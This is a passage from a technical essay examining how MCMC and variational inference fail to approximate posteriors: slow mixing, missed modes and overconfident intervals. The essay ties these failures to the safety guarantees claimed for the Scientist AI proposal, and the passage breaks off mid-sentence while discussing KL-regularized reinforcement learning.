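Scientist AI addresses misspecification by making the class of theories as broad as possible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires the class to contain a correct causal model (Requirement 3.11), and supports this by arguing that the models are programs of unrestricted length, which can express every known scientific theory. This is fairly convincing for the examples above, since a fair coin and a regression with varying noise can both be written as short programs. Even if no program computes a coin's exact bias, programs that specify more of its digits can come arbitrarily close in KL divergence. Jewson agrees that a better-specified model would remove many of the problems, but warns that misspecification remains possible even in some very complex models.

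The answer also concerns the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that a network with limited compute will underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation to work out. Such theories lose posterior probability to approximations that need less computation, as quantum physics does to chemistry for large molecules. They see this as a reason why useful approximate theories exist, and for ordinary science they are probably right. But a true theory can therefore have positive prior probability and still drop out of the trained system's posterior, and the harm bounds do not cover that case.

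## How long a Markov chain takes to reach its target

Practical methods can only approximate the exact posterior, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) has the longest record among them. In MCMC, a program takes a random walk through the hypotheses, following rules that make the fraction of time it spends in each region approach that region's posterior probability. The guarantee is asymptotic, but statisticians have studied for decades, in theory and in practice, how many steps it takes to get close.

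### The Metropolis algorithm

The Metropolis algorithm needs only a function $w(x)$ proportional to the target $\pi(x)$. For a posterior, this is the prior times the likelihood, which is usually easy to compute for one hypothesis even when nobody can add it up over all of them. From the current state $x$, the program

1. proposes a nearby state $z$, using a rule that is as likely to propose $z$ from $x$ as $x$ from $z$;
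2. computes the ratio $w(z)/w(x)$;
3. moves to $z$ if the ratio is at least one, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio. If it doesn't move, it counts $x$ again.

To see why this works, let $k(x,z)$ be the probability of proposing $z$ from $x$. If the chain's distribution is already $\pi$, the probability of being at $x$ and then moving to $z$ is

$$\pi(x)\,k(x,z)\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi(x)}\Big)=k(x,z)\min\big(\pi(x),\pi(z)\big).$$

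The right-hand side is the same with $x$ and $z$ swapped, so moves in the two directions cancel and the distribution stays at $\pi$. If the chain can also get from any region to any other and does not cycle, then its distribution converges to $\pi$ by a standard theorem.

Neither condition involves time. Suppose there are three hypotheses in a row. The outer two have almost half the probability each, the middle one has probability $\varepsilon$, and the program proposes a step left or right with equal probability. From an outer hypothesis it proposes the middle one half the time and accepts with probability about $2\varepsilon$, so it leaves with probability about $\varepsilon$ per step. The theorem applies for every positive $\varepsilon$, but the total variation distance from the target after $t$ steps is about $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, this distance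 takes about 690 million steps to fall to 1/4, the tolerance conventionally used to define the mixing time.

The factor $1-\varepsilon$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, and the spectral gap is one minus that eigenvalue, here $\varepsilon$. (If some eigenvalues are negative, the definition uses their absolute values.) Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, give the general relation. For a broad class of chains, a measure of distance from the target shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\text{gap}$ per step, so the number of steps needed is about

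$$\frac{1}{\text{gap}}\,\ln\frac{\text{initial distance}}{\text{tolerance}} .$$

A small gap usually comes from a bottleneck. If a region has at most half the target's probability, and a chain in equilibrium there leaves it in one step with probability $\Phi$, then the gap is at most $2\Phi$. We can therefore prove that a chain is slow by finding one region that is hard to leave, but to prove that it is fast we have to rule out bottlenecks everywhere. This is probably the main reason useful upper bounds on mixing times are scarce for complicated targets.

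### Two Gaussians and a valley

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred at $-m$ and $m$, and a Metropolis chain with small steps starts near the left peak. To reach the right peak, the chain must pass through zero, where the density is lower than at the peaks by a factor of about $\tfrac12e^{m^2/2}$. The crossing time grows roughly as $e^{m^2/2}$, which is about 3,000 steps for $m=4$, $7\times10^7$ for $m=6$ and $5\times10^{21}$ for $m=10$. At a million steps per second, these crossings take 3 milliseconds, about a minute and 160 million years.

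These figures leave out a factor that depends on the step size. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the true counts are around 100 times higher. For steps as wide as a mode, Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018) give the exponent $m^2/2$ in *Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains*. This seems too high, because such a chain can jump over the bottom of the valley. Integrating the flow across zero gives an exponent nearer to $0.4m^2$. The chain would still need roughly $10^7$ steps for $m=6$ and $3\times10^{18}$ for $m=10$.

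The chain samples its first mode almost perfectly long before it crosses to the second. Mangoubi and colleagues show that its distribution stays extremely close to the left bell curve alone for a very long time. With $m=6$ and a million small steps, the chance of a crossing is at most about 1.5%, so the run will almost certainly give a mean near $-6$ and a variance near 1, when the correct values are 0 and 37. Its averages are steady and don't change when the run is made twice as long, so the output gives no sign that half the distribution is missing.

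Better proposals do not necessarily help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats $-\ln\pi$ as the height of a landscape. It gives a particle a random push, follows its motion and proposes the end point, which lets it travel far in one step. But the particle crosses the ridge between the modes only if it has enough energy, which in this example also has probability of order $e^{-m^2/2}$. *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (2018) reports numerical values for HMC's spectral gap on a similar target with two modes, and they agree closely with the upper bound from the bottleneck.

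### Evolutionary trees

Biologists use MCMC to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. Each state of the chain is a tree with the species at its tips, and each step detaches part of the tree and reattaches it elsewhere. The data are $N$ characters (roughly, positions in the DNA). In *Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees*, Mossel and Vigoda (2005) proved that the time such chains need to converge can grow exponentially with $N$, even though the chain can appear from plots of the likelihood to converge quickly to a single tree.

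*Limitations of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian Inference of phylogeny* (Mossel and Vigoda, 2006) gives the full proof using only five species, which have 15 possible tree shapes. Half the characters come from a tree that pairs species 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and half from a tree that pairs 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. Each of these trees accounts for two of the four pairings in the data, and every other tree accounts for at most one, so the other trees fit exponentially worse as $N$ grows. No single rearrangement turns one of the two trees into the other, so the chain has to pass through one of these worse-fitting trees. The mixing time is therefore at least $c\,\varepsilon\,e^{cN}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the prior density and $c$ is a positive constant.

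So more data make the computation harder, even though a consistency theorem applies only as the amount of data grows without limit. But the lower bound is also asymptotic. Its proof holds for mutation probabilities that are "sufficiently small" and doesn't give the value of $c$, so a biologist with 1,000 characters can't use it to predict how long a chain will take.

Phylogenetics practitioners replied in *Science* with *Comment on "Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees"* (2006). They accepted that the chains perform poorly on mixtures of dissimilar trees, but called the conditions artificial. They argued that standard convergence checks would detect the problem in real data and that correcting the misspecified model would solve it.

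The analysis is misspecified because it fits one tree to data from two, so even a fully converged chain would mislead. With enough data, the exact posterior puts nearly all its weight on whichever tree the data happen to favour, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and two theories that assume opposite biases.

Later work gives less support to the objection about artificial conditions. *Phylogeny of Mixture Models* proves that some chains converge exponentially slowly even when the two trees in the mixture have the same shape and differ only in their mutation rates. Mossel and Vigoda left open whether chains always converge quickly when the data come from a single tree. *Fast Convergence of MCMC Algorithms for Phylogenetic Reconstruction with Homogeneous Data* (2010) shows fast convergence in that setting for closely related species.

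Whidden and Matsen (2015), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, also call the mixture contrived, but they found separate peaks in several of 17 real data sets. They estimated the posterior for each data set by running ten chains for a billion iterations each. In one data set with 27 species, the posterior had a second peak with about 20% of the probability. The best trees in the two peaks were only two rearrangements apart, but the tree between them was so improbable that no chain visited it. Whidden and Matsen then ran the popular program MrBayes ten times with its default settings, using a standard check that stops the analysis when independent runs agree. Two of the ten analyses passed this check but missed the second peak, and so reported 95–99% support for four groupings of species that should have had 75–80%.

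More recent data sets are harder. In *Biological causes and impacts of rugged tree landscapes in phylodynamic inference*, Gao, Brusselmans and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 15 large virus data sets from high-impact studies, running ten chains on each for 400 million or a billion iterations. The chains still disagreed at the end on seven data sets, mixed slowly on five others, and had no problem on the remaining three.

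With 551 Lassa virus sequences, four chains stayed on one peak, four stayed on another, and two crossed once each. Those were the only crossings in five billion iterations, although a single rearrangement of the tree connects the peaks. The program proposed that rearrangement 36 times in one direction and accepted it twice. It proposed the reverse 43 times and never accepted it. A proposal could succeed only if the evolutionary rates on the affected branches already happened to suit the new tree.

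The cause was two sequences that probably each came from a mixture of viruses in one sample. Without them, the second peak disappeared and the chains agreed. This supports both sides of the 2005 dispute, because data from more than one tree do occur and trap chains, and correcting the data fixes the problem once someone has found the error.

Gao and colleagues also provide the best defence of short runs. The mixing time is set by the hardest question one could ask about the posterior, and most users ask only a few. The first 2% of a run gave almost the same history of the viruses' population size as the whole run, even when the trees hadn't converged. Other conclusions were less robust. Five of the ten chains dated the origin of HIV subtype B to around 1960, which fits the hypothesis that Haitian professionals carried it from the Congo, but the other five dated it significantly earlier.

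Harrington, Wishingrad and Thomson (2020) surveyed more than 18,000 analyses in *Properties of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Performance across Many Empirical Alignments*. Only about 37% met the usual standard for agreement between independent chains on the evolutionary tree, although many of the rest might have met it with longer runs.

### Flattening the target

The usual remedy for valleys is tempering. The program also runs chains on flattened versions of the target, proportional to $\pi(x)^\beta$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and occasionally proposes to swap the states of two chains. A chain at low $\beta$ crosses valleys easily, and swaps can move the states it reaches to the chain at $\beta=1$.

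This often works well. Phylogenetics programs include a version called Metropolis coupling. On the 27-species data set of Whidden and Matsen, it cut the average time for a round trip through the most probable trees from 3.4 million iterations to 171,000, a 20-fold reduction, though each iteration took four times the computation. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009) proves that, for mixtures of normal distributions with equal variances, a suitable set of temperatures makes the mixing time polynomial in the dimension.

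With unequal variances, the result reverses. Woodard and colleagues consider an equal mixture of two normal distributions in $M$ dimensions, with standard deviations $\sigma_1>\sigma_2$, and prove that tempering takes exponentially long in $M$ for any number and choice of temperatures. Flattening changes how much probability each peak has. At a given $\beta$, the ratio of the narrow peak's share to the wide peak's is about

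$$\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^{M(1-\beta)} .$$

For standard deviations of 6 and 5 in 1,000 dimensions, the narrow peak's share of the probability is about $3\times10^{-40}$ at $\beta=1/2$. The chain has practically no chance of entering that peak at values of $\beta$ where it can move freely, and by the time $\beta$ is high enough to give the peak a noticeable share, the chain can no longer cross the valley between the peaks. Practitioners commonly assumed that a sampler was mixing well if its hottest chain moved freely and swaps between neighbouring temperatures were frequent. That assumption was mistaken, because both can be true here even though the sampler mixes poorly.

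Tempering can even be slower than the plain Metropolis chain. *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models* (2015) gives an example from statistical physics in which it is slower by more than any polynomial factor. But statisticians already knew that a narrow peak in a large space is hard to find, and Woodard and colleagues suspect that no general method can find one efficiently, which would mean the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from tempering.

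### Slow chains without a valley

Chains can also be slow when the target has only one mode. In a regression with a yes-or-no outcome, a popular sampler gives each observation a hidden continuous variable, then alternates between drawing the hidden variables given the coefficients and drawing the coefficients given the hidden variables. Both draws are easy, and the sampler never rejects a move. Johndrow, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Inefficiency of Data Augmentation for Large Sample Imbalanced Data*, studied this sampler when one outcome is rare. They proved that the spectral gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, and found that the sampler was also slow in simulations and on a data set from online advertising.

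Suppose 10 of a million people click on an advertisement, and a probit model estimates the click rate with a single coefficient. Ten clicks leave the coefficient uncertain by about 0.07. But once the program has fixed a million hidden variables, each with a variance of 1, the coefficient can move by only about 0.001 per step. A random walk needs about the square of the ratio of uncertainty to step size, or roughly 5,000 steps, to produce one effectively independent draw.

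Johndrow and colleagues report that samplers without the hidden variables mix rapidly on the same advertising data. *Ultimate Pólya Gamma Samplers* (2020) confirms the extreme inefficiency of the original samplers and offers a modified version, still with hidden variables, that largely avoids it. Mixing time therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the target distribution.

### Neural networks

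A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights, which may number in the millions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports the most ambitious early attempt to sample one faithfully. The team ran several Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chains on modern networks, computing every gradient on the full training set, using hundreds of specialised processors. They chose HMC partly because it is guaranteed to sample from the true posterior asymptotically, but they presented it as the most precise tool then available, not as exact.

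*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed their samples from three chains for an image classifier. On some kinds of corrupted images, accuracy differed between chains by up to 8%, much more than it varied within any one chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. Each chain therefore seems to have sampled a different region.

A Markov chain can miss some modes of a neural network without harm. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 20 units therefore has $20!\approx2.4\times10^{18}$ equivalent arrangements, and a chain needs to visit only one of them. Missing the others can't explain the differences in accuracy, because equivalent arrangements make identical predictions.

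Full-batch HMC is too expensive for most uses. The cheaper alternative, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is close to ordinary training with added noise. Writing $U=-\ln\pi$, one step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,\nabla U(x_t)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi_t ,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. SGLD estimates the gradient from a small batch of data and usually omits the Metropolis accept-or-reject step. Standard convergence theorems for this update assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate everywhere.

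*From Global to Local* (2025) argues that this assumption probably fails for neural networks because their loss surfaces are degenerate, meaning the loss stays flat in some directions around its minima. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then a weight $b$, with loss $(ab-1)^2$. Its minima form the curve $ab=1$. Far from that curve, the gradient grows like the cube of the weights, so its rate of change has no fixed bound. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, the update without an accept-or-reject step can diverge at any step size.

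This negative result is also asymptotic and easy to overstate. For the one-dimensional target $e^{-x^4/4}$, the gradient is $x^3$, and once $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/h}$, each update overshoots by more than the last. With $h=0.5$ the threshold is 2 and the noise has standard deviation 1, so the run will probably blow up within a few dozen steps. With $h=0.01$ the threshold is about 14. The run will still diverge eventually, but a chain that starts near zero would take far longer to get there than anyone could wait. The theory is therefore consistent with practitioners not seeing SGLD diverge, but they still have no convergence guarantee. In response, *From Global to Local* gives up on sampling the whole posterior and proposes a benchmark for sampling the neighbourhood of one trained network.

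Finite-time results exist under narrower conditions. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) studies networks scaled so that their weights barely move during training. It proves that the expected excess loss shrinks exponentially, with explicit constants, until a matrix built from the network's derivatives first becomes degenerate. A main difficulty of the analysis is showing that this is unlikely ever to happen. The theorem bounds the loss, not the distance to a posterior, so it is a result about optimization rather than sampling.

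### Targets with finite-time bounds

Mathematicians have proved the kind of bound missing above for one large family of targets, those that are log-concave. A target is log-concave if $U=-\ln\pi$ is convex, meaning that $U$ curves upwards or is straight in every direction. Such a target has no separate modes with a valley between them. The mixture of two Gaussians is log-concave exactly when $m\le1$. At $m=6$ it is not, because the curvature of $U$ at zero is $-35$.

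The simplest case is a target whose curvature lies between two positive numbers $c$ and $L$ everywhere. If two chains run the update above from different starting points, with exact gradients and the same noise, the noise cancels in the difference between them. With $h=1/L$, each step multiplies the distance between the chains by at most $1-c/L$. The user can therefore calculate, before running anything, how many steps will bring the chains within a given distance of each other. If $L/c$ is 100, two chains that start 1,000 apart will be within 0.01 of each other after about 1,150 steps, in any number of dimensions.

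The lower limit on curvature pulls the chains together, and the upper limit determines how large a step is safe. A bias from the step size remains. For a standard normal target, the chain settles at a variance of $1/(1-h/2)$ instead of 1. With $h=0.1$, the resulting KL divergence is under 0.001 nats in one dimension, but errors in separate dimensions add up to about 0.7 nats in 1,000 dimensions. To keep the total fixed in this example, the step size must shrink as the inverse square root of the dimension, so the number of steps grows only as the square root of the dimension.

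Durmus and Moulines (2015), in *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, prove finite-time bounds in total variation for this update, focusing on how the bounds depend on dimension. *Log-concave sampling* (2018) gives explicit bounds, in terms of the dimension and the desired accuracy, for versions with an accept-or-reject step. It notes that many earlier convergence results were asymptotic or had constants nobody could compute. *The Langevin Monte Carlo algorithm in the non-smooth log-concave case* (2021) proves polynomial bounds when $U$ is convex with a bounded slope, even if it has corners.

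These results cover some widely used models, such as logistic regression with a Gaussian prior. Its posterior is log-concave, and bounds on its curvature follow from the prior and the data. The posterior of a neural network with a hidden layer is generally not log-concave. A log-concave density must be at least as high halfway between two equally probable points as at the points themselves. Swapping two hidden units gives an equally probable set of weights, but halfway between the two sets both units are identical, and the network usually fits the data worse.

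Some targets with several modes also have bounds, but these can be very loose. Woodard and colleagues quote a lower bound on the spectral gap of tempering that applies to any target. For two modes and ten temperatures, the bound guarantees a gap of only about $8\times10^{-11}$, even if every factor that depends on the target takes its best possible value. The bound therefore can't rule out that the sampler needs more than ten billion steps, though it may need far fewer.

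The posterior that Bengio and colleagues want for Scientist AI ranges over causal models of the world. These models are discrete structures, like evolutionary trees, and a Markov chain may have to pass through improbable models to get from one probable model to another. Log-concavity can't be used to bound the mixing time on such a space, so a developer would need a separate proof that the chain has no severe bottleneck.

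## Variational inference and the modes it misses

Variational inference replaces the random walk of a Markov chain with an optimization problem. The analyst chooses a family of distributions that are easy to work with, and a program searches it for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually much faster than running a Markov chain. But even with unlimited computation, the program can at best find the closest member of the family, which may be far from the posterior.

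### The evidence lower bound

As in the Metropolis algorithm, let $w(\theta)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis times its likelihood, and let $Z$ be the total of $w$ over all hypotheses, so that the posterior is $\pi=w/Z$. Statisticians call $Z$ the evidence and usually can't compute it. For any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln\pi(\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln w(\theta)\big]+\ln Z .$$

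Rearranging gives

$$\ln Z=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln w(\theta)-\ln q(\theta)\big]}_{\mathrm{ELBO}(q)}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the first term never exceeds $\ln Z$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since $\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, raising the ELBO by one nat lowers the KL divergence by one nat. If the family contains the posterior, the posterior uniquely maximizes the ELBO.

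A program can estimate the ELBO by drawing samples from $q$ and evaluating $w$ at each one, without knowing $Z$ or sampling from the posterior. But we can't tell from the ELBO alone how good the approximation is. An ELBO of $-1{,}050$ is exact if $\ln Z$ is also $-1{,}050$, but 50 nats too low if $\ln Z$ is $-1{,}000$. Because the ELBO is an average over $q$, a region where $q$ has no probability contributes nothing to it, however probable that region is under the posterior. Training on log loss does penalize such omissions, because it minimizes the divergence in the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. However, it requires samples from the target, which variational inference doesn't have.

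### The best factorized approximation

The most common choice is the factorized or "mean-field" family, which treats the unknowns as independent. If the posterior for two unknowns is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best factorized approximation gives each unknown the variance it would have if the other were known, which is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The means are right, but the variances are so small that a nominal 95% interval for either unknown contains only about 61% of its posterior probability. Two independent Gaussians with variance 1 are also in the family and have the right variances, but they put a lot of probability where the posterior has almost none. Their KL divergence is therefore 3.43 nats, against 0.83 for the best approximation.

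Suppose the posterior has two well-separated modes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If $q$ matches the larger mode exactly and leaves out the smaller, its density is $\pi/0.9$ wherever it is positive, and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$ nats. Leaving out a mode with probability $10^{-6}$ adds only about $10^{-6}$ nats, and a slight misfit in the shape of the main mode can easily add more. If all the hypotheses that predict disaster from some action are in the omitted mode, the approximation changes the estimated risk from one in a million to zero while barely increasing the loss.

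Including both modes would still be slightly better, but a factorized family often can't do it. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, consider two equally probable Gaussian modes, for example at $(-3,-3)$ and $(3,3)$. If each coordinate can be near $-3$ or near $3$, independence also puts probability at $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$, where the posterior has practically none. Putting a quarter of the probability at each corner gives a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats, compared with 0.69 for keeping only one mode. Sheng and colleagues prove an explicit bound on how much probability any factorized optimum can give to the second mode, which is about 1.8% in this example. The bound applies whatever algorithm finds the optimum, so more computation cannot recover the second mode.

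The optimum doesn't always keep the more probable mode. Suppose one mode has a correlation of 0.9 between its coordinates and the other has none. Keeping the correlated mode adds 0.83 nats to the divergence, so the optimum keeps it only if it has more than about 70% of the posterior probability. Sheng and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for fully separated modes. Near the threshold, a small change in the data can switch the whole approximation from one mode to the other.

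A richer variational family can capture the missed modes. Sheng and colleagues also let the program rotate the coordinates. In their example with two equal modes, a 45-degree rotation puts both modes on one axis, so a factorized distribution can match the target exactly. They leave posteriors with more than two modes to future work. Missing a mode is harmless when the modes differ only in the labels of the model's components.

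### Consistent estimates with the wrong uncertainty

Variational inference can still be consistent. Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, study models with a fixed number of parameters, which may also have hidden variables for each observation. They prove that, under certain conditions, the mean of the variational posterior converges to the true parameters as the data grow, with approximately normal errors. Intuitively, the posterior shrinks to a single point, and a distribution concentrated at one point factorizes because it has no correlations between parameters.

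The approximation can still fail to converge to the posterior. In the Gaussian example, suppose that with $n$ observations the exact variances are $1/n$ and the correlation stays at 0.9. The factorized variances are then $0.19/n$. Both sets of variances go to zero, but the approximation's nominal 95% interval contains 61% of the posterior at every $n$, and the total variation distance between the two distributions never shrinks. Wang and Blei state that the factorized posterior is too narrow, but their introduction mistakenly claims that it recovers the marginal variances. It recovers the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, which gives the factor of 0.19 in this example.

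A variational approximation can miss a mode and still be consistent, for a similar reason. If two modes start with equal probability and the data favour one by 0.01 nats per observation, the other still has about 10% of the probability after 220 observations. The consistency theorem describes what happens once the second mode has become negligible, but an analyst with 220 observations still needs to account for that mode.

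Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Convergence and Asymptotic Normality of Variational Bayesian Approximations*, proved that the usual variational algorithm converges locally to the true value for a class of models with missing data. Their 2005 paper, *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations*, reported that the resulting intervals are too narrow. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor* (2026) summarizes the finding for mixture models, where the labels showing which component produced each data point are missing. The limiting covariance is the one an analyst would get if those labels were observed. If the missing labels remove half the information about a parameter, a nominal 95% interval will contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

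*Bend to Mend* (2025) proposes a correction. The method starts with a broader class of approximations that rescale the posterior, then picks one whose intervals have the right coverage. The paper presents this as the first known method to recalibrate variational intervals with theoretical guarantees.

Even the point estimates can be wrong in the limit of unlimited data. Wang and Blei's result requires the parameters that maximize the ELBO to be consistent, and this can fail when a program learns parameters and approximates hidden variables together. For given parameters, the highest achievable ELBO is the log likelihood minus the smallest achievable KL divergence between the approximation and the true posterior. If that divergence varies with the parameters, maximizing the ELBO biases the estimates towards values for which the approximation is good.

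For example, suppose each observation is a pair of hidden variables with variance 1 and an unknown correlation, plus independent noise of variance 1 on each. If the true correlation is 0.9, maximum likelihood converges to 0.9 as the data grows, but maximizing the ELBO with a factorized $q$ for each pair converges to about 0.39, because a lower correlation makes the posterior over the hidden variables easier for $q$ to approximate.

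*Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) analyses this bias in time-series models. Approximations that treat time steps as independent also fail to carry uncertainty from one step to the next. The best approximation for learning is the one whose error depends least on the parameters, even if another has a smaller error. *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations* (Wang and Titterington, 2004) proves that neither mean-field nor variational Bayes estimators are always consistent for linear time-series models with hidden states, although the mean-field estimator is consistent if the noise is small enough.

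*Statistical Foundation of Variational Bayes Neural Networks* (2020) shows that if a neural network's variational posterior is consistent, the fitted function converges to the true one. Like Wang and Blei's theorem, this result concerns the distribution that maximizes the ELBO, but training may stop at a different one.

### Small divergences and large errors

A small KL divergence does not even guarantee accurate means and variances. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, prove this with single-mode distributions. In one example, $q$ is a standard normal distribution and the posterior is a Student $t$ distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, with 2.01 degrees of freedom. The posterior's variance is 201 and that of $q$ is 1, yet the KL divergence is below 0.12 nats. In another example, the mean can be wrong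 by any number of posterior standard deviations while the divergence stays below 0.9. Both divergences are small for variational inference, where Huggins and colleagues say values can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

A second mode can make the mismatch even greater. If the main mode has variance 1 and a second mode with probability $10^{-6}$ is 10,000 units away, the posterior variance is about 101. But an approximation that omits the second mode has variance 1 and a KL divergence of about $10^{-6}$.

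Huggins and colleagues reply with bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the version of this distance that averages squared movements is at most $\varepsilon$, then the mean and every standard deviation are accurate to within $\varepsilon$. To bound the distance, they use the ELBO, which is a lower bound on $\ln Z$, together with an upper bound called CUBO. The gap between these bounds restricts how much $q$ and the posterior can differ, and they use the spread of $q$ to convert this restriction into a bound on the distance.

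The bounds are non-asymptotic but loose. On a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, where the posterior's scale is about 10, a good approximation had an error of 0.14 in the mean, compared with a bound of 15. A badly parameterized version of the model had a bound of 983, which correctly indicated a problem. In a small regression with a posterior scale of 0.93, an approximation that allowed for correlation had errors of about 0.01 and a bound of 0.39.

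Missing modes cause a more serious problem because the inequality holds for the exact CUBO, but a program estimates the CUBO from samples of $q$. Suppose $q$ is a standard normal distribution, and the posterior is a mixture of 90% $q$ and 10% a copy of $q$ centred 12 units away. The exact divergence needed for the bound is about 139 nats. But a million samples from $q$ would almost certainly all land near the first mode, where the posterior is practically 0.9 times $q$, so the estimated bound would be close to zero. Huggins and colleagues recommend a $q$ with somewhat heavier tails and an initial check with a diagnostic called Pareto $\hat k$, but both still rely on samples from $q$.

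### Modes lost during training

Modern variational families, such as normalizing flows, can represent many modes. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple noise into a complicated distribution through a series of invertible steps. If the family contains the target, the distribution that maximizes the ELBO covers every mode, but training can still lose some.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, isolate this problem by approximating a mixture of two Gaussians with another mixture of two Gaussians. The target's centres are at a distance $R$ from the origin, in opposite directions. In the simplest case, the approximation starts with the correct weights and only its centres need to change. Above a critical value of $R$, a second stable solution appears, with both components of the approximation near the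 same mode. If gradient descent with small steps gets close to this solution, more training brings it closer.

When the modes are far apart, the two components of $q$ hardly affect each other until the components are close together. Each component's starting point determines which mode it moves towards, and if both move towards the same mode, no component covers the other. Random starting points in high dimensions are almost equally far from both modes. The analysis by Soletskyi and colleagues implies that if the modes have unequal weights and the dimension is much larger than $R^4$, both components will usually go to the heavier mode. When the component weights were also optimized, one typically fell to zero. A normalizing flow behaved similarly in two dimensions, finding both modes at $R=2.5$ but only one at $R=3.1$.

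A different start can therefore help, whereas for the factorized optimum with two equal modes it only changes which mode the approximation fits. Restarts can also recover the weights of the modes. A run that fits one mode exactly has an ELBO of $\ln Z$ plus the logarithm of that mode's probability. If one run finds a mode with probability 0.9 and another finds a mode with probability 0.1, their ELBOs differ by $\ln 9\approx2.2$ nats, and the analyst can use this difference to weight the two fits 9 to 1. But if no run finds a mode, the ELBOs provide no evidence that it exists.

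Another remedy is annealing, which first fits a flattened target and then gradually restores the real one. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) analyzes this approach theoretically for Gaussian mixtures. Annealing probably has the same trouble with narrow modes that tempering does.

Researchers are still working on mode collapse in neural samplers, which are networks trained to sample from a target using only its unnormalized density. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) describes how it happens in samplers that turn noise into a sample over many steps. Early in training, few of the sampler's trajectories reach probable regions, and these few dominate the updates. The sampler then generates more trajectories like them and trains on those. In a magnetic model at low temperature, the target has two modes, with all spins up or all spins down, but an existing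 method quickly collapsed to one of them and stayed there.

*Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (He, Blessing and colleagues, 2026) also describes existing samplers for discrete problems as prone to mode collapse. The paper reports that its method substantially reduces this collapse, and applies the method to systems with up to 2,500 sites. This is progress on targets that a factorized approximation would handle badly, but it does not rule out collapse on a new target.

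*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) notes that practitioners monitor the ELBO and the effective sample size, an estimate of how many independent samples from the target the output is worth. Both are averages over the sampler's own output, so they don't help much in telling whether the sampler has missed a mode. The paper proposes a check that needs no samples from the target, and argues that detecting missing probability takes less computation than fixing it.

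### Language models trained with a KL penalty

Developers use the same mathematics when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to produce answers $y$ with a high reward $r(y)$. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained base model $\pi_0$, so that the training objective for the new model $q$ is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

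Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite this as

$$J(q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimum $\pi^*$ has the form of a posterior, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and $J/\beta$ is the ELBO. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

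Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty helps. Without it, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every answer. The penalty makes the target a distribution, which they argue is why fine-tuned models can keep the base model's fluency and diversity. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an AI safety paper, notes that RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty approaches a form of variational Bayesian inference "as it converges". It adds that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

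But a posterior can itself have nearly all its probability in one mode. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under the optimum:

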